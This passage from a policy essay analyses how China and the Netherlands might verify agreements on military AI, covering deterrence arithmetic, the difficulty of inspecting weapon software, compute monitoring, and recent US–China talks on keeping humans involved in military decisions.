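With these numbers, a 25% chance of detection each year is enough to remove the gain from cheating, so inspections don't have to be perfect. In general, if *d* is the weight a government gives to next year compared with this one, the chance of detection must be at least (1 − *d*)/*d*. A government that expects a war soon gives less weight to later years. At *d* = 0.6 the chance of detection would have to be at least 67%, and below 0.5 even certain detection would not deter it.

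Frequent false accusations can do almost as much damage as missed violations. If a mistaken accusation ended the agreement in one year out of ten, the value of keeping it would fall from 15 points to about 12, barely more than a cheat would expect with a 50% chance of being caught.

The calculation also assumes that a year's lead is worth only 5 points. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes Donald Trump as saying of AI on 20 November, "Whoever wins SI wins". "SI", for "super intelligence", is his administration's term for AI. A government that believes a single year's lead could decide the whole contest might value it at 15 points. Cheating would then be worth 19 points even if the other side were sure to find out a year later, so no inspection that takes a year would be enough.

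Some rules don't create this dilemma. A drone that can't be recalled may also attack its owner's troops or start a war that its owner doesn't want. Suppose this risk reduces the gain from arming alone from 5 points to 2. China and NATO then each do best by showing restraint, as long as they expect the other to do the same, so they would need reassurance more than inspectors. This is probably why governments find it easier to agree on keeping AI out of nuclear decisions than on limiting how many drones they buy.

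The game is a poor model of China and the Netherlands. The Dutch government considers Russia the greatest direct threat, according to the Ministerie van Defensie's *Defensienota 2026* (2026), and China mainly compares itself with the United States. Even if both kept a bilateral agreement perfectly, it would not bind the rival that each is arming against.

### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

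Missiles are large, and countries need factories to build them and bases to keep them. Under New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, each country could make up to 18 inspections a year at the other's sites and check how many warheads a missile carried. An inspector who counted the missiles at a base could be fairly sure that there wouldn't be far more the next day.

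An army can change a weapon's software overnight. Suppose a treaty allows a drone to attack only after an officer approves the target. Inspectors visit a base, examine the program and find the approval step. That evening, engineers could load a version without it. The drones would look the same from the outside, and the army could copy the new version to a thousand more within hours.

A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file that changes with almost any edit, would help a little. Inspectors could record the fingerprint of the approved program and later compare it with the fingerprints of programs on randomly chosen drones. A match would show that those drones still carried the approved program, but not what the army would load once a war began.

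Frequent software updates would also make compliance harder to check. During recent exercises, Dutch engineers and companies adapted drones just behind a simulated front line, and the defence ministry wants to make this normal practice. In Ukraine, a drone can become useless within weeks if its makers don't respond to new jamming. An army that updates its software this often could hardly wait for inspectors to approve each version.

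Examining a program may not show what it will do, either. A program that recognises tanks has usually learned from thousands of pictures, and what it has learned is stored as a huge set of numbers that no inspector can simply read. People have to test it instead, but no set of tests covers every kind of weather, camouflage and damage. In May 2026 the Dutch government said it was still researching how to verify and validate military AI for safe use (Jagtenberg, El Boujdaini and Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, 2026, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*). Foreign inspectors with a few days' access would find this much harder than an army with full access to its own systems.

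Armies also have a good reason to refuse that access, because the information needed to check a rule on software is often what an enemy would want. An inspector who could test a tank-recognition program freely would learn which paint or netting fools it. By contrast, governments could let others count their missiles without revealing much about how to defeat them.

Most of the technology used in military AI also has civilian uses. A program that counts lorries on a motorway can be adapted to find military convoys, and the same data centre can run both. Almost no government would accept a ban on the underlying technology, so a rule has to cover how armies use it, which is hardest for outsiders to observe.

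### What governments could check

Exchanging testing practices would be the easiest first step. Chinese and Dutch engineers could explain how they test whether a program mistakes tractors for tanks, how many errors they accept, and who can stop a system that fails, without showing each other the program or its results. Each side might copy a better method, and both would have a clearer idea of what "tested" means. But an army can describe excellent tests and then skip them when it needs a system quickly, so the exchange would do more to improve testing than to prove compliance.

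Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both China and the Netherlands, requires governments to review whether a new weapon would be unlawful, but not to publish the result. The two governments could exchange their review methods, as the A Coruña declaration suggested, or a summary of how they reviewed one system. A review can become outdated when the software changes, and a government may decide that a program which only proposes targets is not a weapon and needs no review. An agreement to repeat reviews after major updates, and to include targeting software, would fill two of the largest gaps, although each government would still be reviewing its own systems.

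Incident channels could stop an accident from becoming a crisis. If a software fault sent a Chinese drone into another country's airspace, Chinese officials could call the other side before it opened fire. This works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary. A government could also blame an intentional attack on a fault. To make that excuse less convincing, armies could keep records of what a system detected and who approved its actions, and deposit digital fingerprints of those records with a third party so that any later changes could be detected.

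Monitoring computing power is the closest equivalent to counting missiles. Training the largest AI models takes thousands of advanced chips in data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Satellites can detect such buildings, and sales records show where many of the chips went. Yang reported that Robin Geiss, the director of UNIDIR, has suggested that the United States and China discuss a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define. Outsiders would have some chance of noticing if someone crossed a threshold based on the amount of computing used to train a model.

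This method misses a lot when applied to weapons. A program that recognises tanks can run on a chip small enough to fit in the drone, and an army may have trained it on a modest number of older chips. Monitors who see a busy data centre don't know whether it is running a translation service or a war game. Companies can also rent computing power abroad without owning any chips. In November the US Commerce Department restricted such rentals by Chinese companies, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

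Dutch export controls give the Netherlands a small role in such monitoring. ASML's engineers visit Chinese chip factories to maintain its machines, so the company probably knows more about the factories' output than most outsiders. But if ASML passed on what its engineers saw, its Chinese customers would soon stop letting them in.

Together, these measures might provide the fairly modest chance of detecting violations that the game requires, though none could come close to the certainty of a missile count. They are more likely to work for rules that leave evidence when followed, such as requirements to keep records or train operators. They are much less likely to work for a rule about what a drone does in the last ten seconds before an attack.

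### A rule without the United States

The United States uses military AI on a much larger scale than the Netherlands. Maven is in service in every American combatant command, and in March 2026 the Pentagon decided to give it stable long-term funding, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. The same report puts the Pentagon's AI spending this year at $13.4 billion. The United States voted against the UN resolution on military AI in 2025 and stayed away from the Geneva talks in June 2026.

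If the United States doesn't accept a rule, China has little reason to obey it when doing so puts China at any disadvantage. In the first table, China would be choosing between 0 points and 1. The Dutch government knows this. According to Jagtenberg and colleagues, the defence minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz, told MPs in May that new agreements can be effective only if the states developing the most advanced AI take part. She named no country, but the description clearly fits the United States and China.

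The Netherlands might also struggle to comply with a treaty that required records of how software had chosen each target. Its officers work in a NATO system built by an American company, and some of the targets they receive may come from American analysts. The Dutch army could keep its own records, but it might not be able to get American ones. The treaty on cluster munitions, which the Netherlands has joined and the United States has not, allows parties to take part in joint operations with countries outside the treaty. A treaty on military AI would need a similar exception, and every such exception would make cheating easier to hide.

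A rule could still do some good, because cheap measures such as training operators help an army whatever its rivals do. According to the Staten-Generaal, a Dutch VVD politician made the opposite point in parliament, calling the focus on human control praiseworthy but warning against naivety because both Russia and Ukraine were using AI at the front. This is a fair objection to a rule that would make Dutch weapons less effective than Russian ones, but a weak one to testing Dutch weapons properly.

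### The talks between the United States and China

The United States discusses AI with China outside the UN. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and an AI dialogue, with an exchange in November. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear which incidents would justify using the channel.

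The US–China AI dialogue is mostly about civilian technology. Bessent said it might cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to armed groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. On 10 November he said the two sides also expected to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

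Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the understanding Xi reached with Joe Biden in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. It isn't clear whether the leaders' conversation replaced the planned November exchange or officials also met separately.

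The agreement is even less formal than the Chinese–Dutch statement. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks mentions it. The same summit produced a written declaration by China, Russia and the United States that a nuclear war must never be fought, so the leaders could put commitments in writing when they wanted to. Trump also said that he and Xi had agreed on minimal safeguards for AI but "didn't get into definitions", according to the translation of his remark in *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a Romanian report citing Reuters.

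Without definitions, the promise may restrain very little. A single drone strike is probably not a "major" action, and a general who approves a list of a thousand proposed targets has been "involved". Liao, who supports the principle, warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

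China presents its talks with the United States as compatible with the UN. Its foreign ministry called the talks an "important pathway" and, in the same answer, asked for a central role for the UN. In October Wang Yi said that the two countries should discuss AI rules that could apply worldwide, according to Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). That would suit China, because the two largest AI powers could settle the substance between them and then ask everyone else to support it. The Netherlands would have less influence over such a text than over one it drafted itself.

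### What a Chinese–Dutch text could add

The statement of 25 November defines no terms. Both governments support human control, for example, but their proposals treat a drone that nobody can recall differently, and the statement doesn't settle such questions. Shared definitions would let officials find out where they disagree. Supporters of such statements would answer that definitions come later, once officials have permission to talk. The new consultations on arms control could give them that permission, and a list of ten example weapons would be a good place to start.

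A standing channel also has some value before a crisis. Diplomats who meet every year know whom to call, and can ask about a strange sentence in a speech before their government reacts to it. Even if a crisis is more likely to involve American forces than Dutch ones, the two countries could use the channel to try out ideas. China might explain its method of legal review to a small country more readily than to the United States, and if that caused no problems, it might later explain the method to others.

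The case that the statement affects votes in New York is weaker, because China had already voted for two Dutch–South Korean resolutions without any bilateral text. The statement could make a difference if the sponsors proposed something more demanding, such as exchanges of testing practice, and used the consultations to keep China's support. That support might also persuade some governments that distrust Western proposals. But it would not bring back the American vote, and the sponsors might have to weaken the text to get China's.

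### Whether such texts take the place of restraint

The opposite view is that a statement like this lets governments look responsible while they continue to arm. The dates support this view, since the Dutch government announced more money for autonomous systems on 19 November and support for governance on 25 November, and the same foreign minister put his name to both. China can point to its agreement with a NATO member when someone asks about its drones. The statement doesn't require either army to cancel, delay or disclose anything, and legislators and journalists who see a governance process under way may ask fewer questions about what it has achieved.

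The best reply is that the statement can only replace restraint that would otherwise have happened, and there is little sign that any would have. The Netherlands is arming because of Russia, and China because of the United States. Neither would have bought fewer drones if Wang and Berendsen had left out the sentence on military AI. Arming and governance are also compatible, since a country can expand its drone industry and still require every drone to be tested and reviewed.

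That reply is convincing for November 2026, when there was nothing to replace. It will be less convincing if either government starts to use the statement as a reason to refuse to do more. China might tell the expert group in Geneva that support for "multilateral governance" makes a binding rule on recall unnecessary. The Dutch government might give the same answer to MPs who ask how officers check the targets that Palantir's software proposes. Either would be fairly easy to notice, because the government would have to say it in public.
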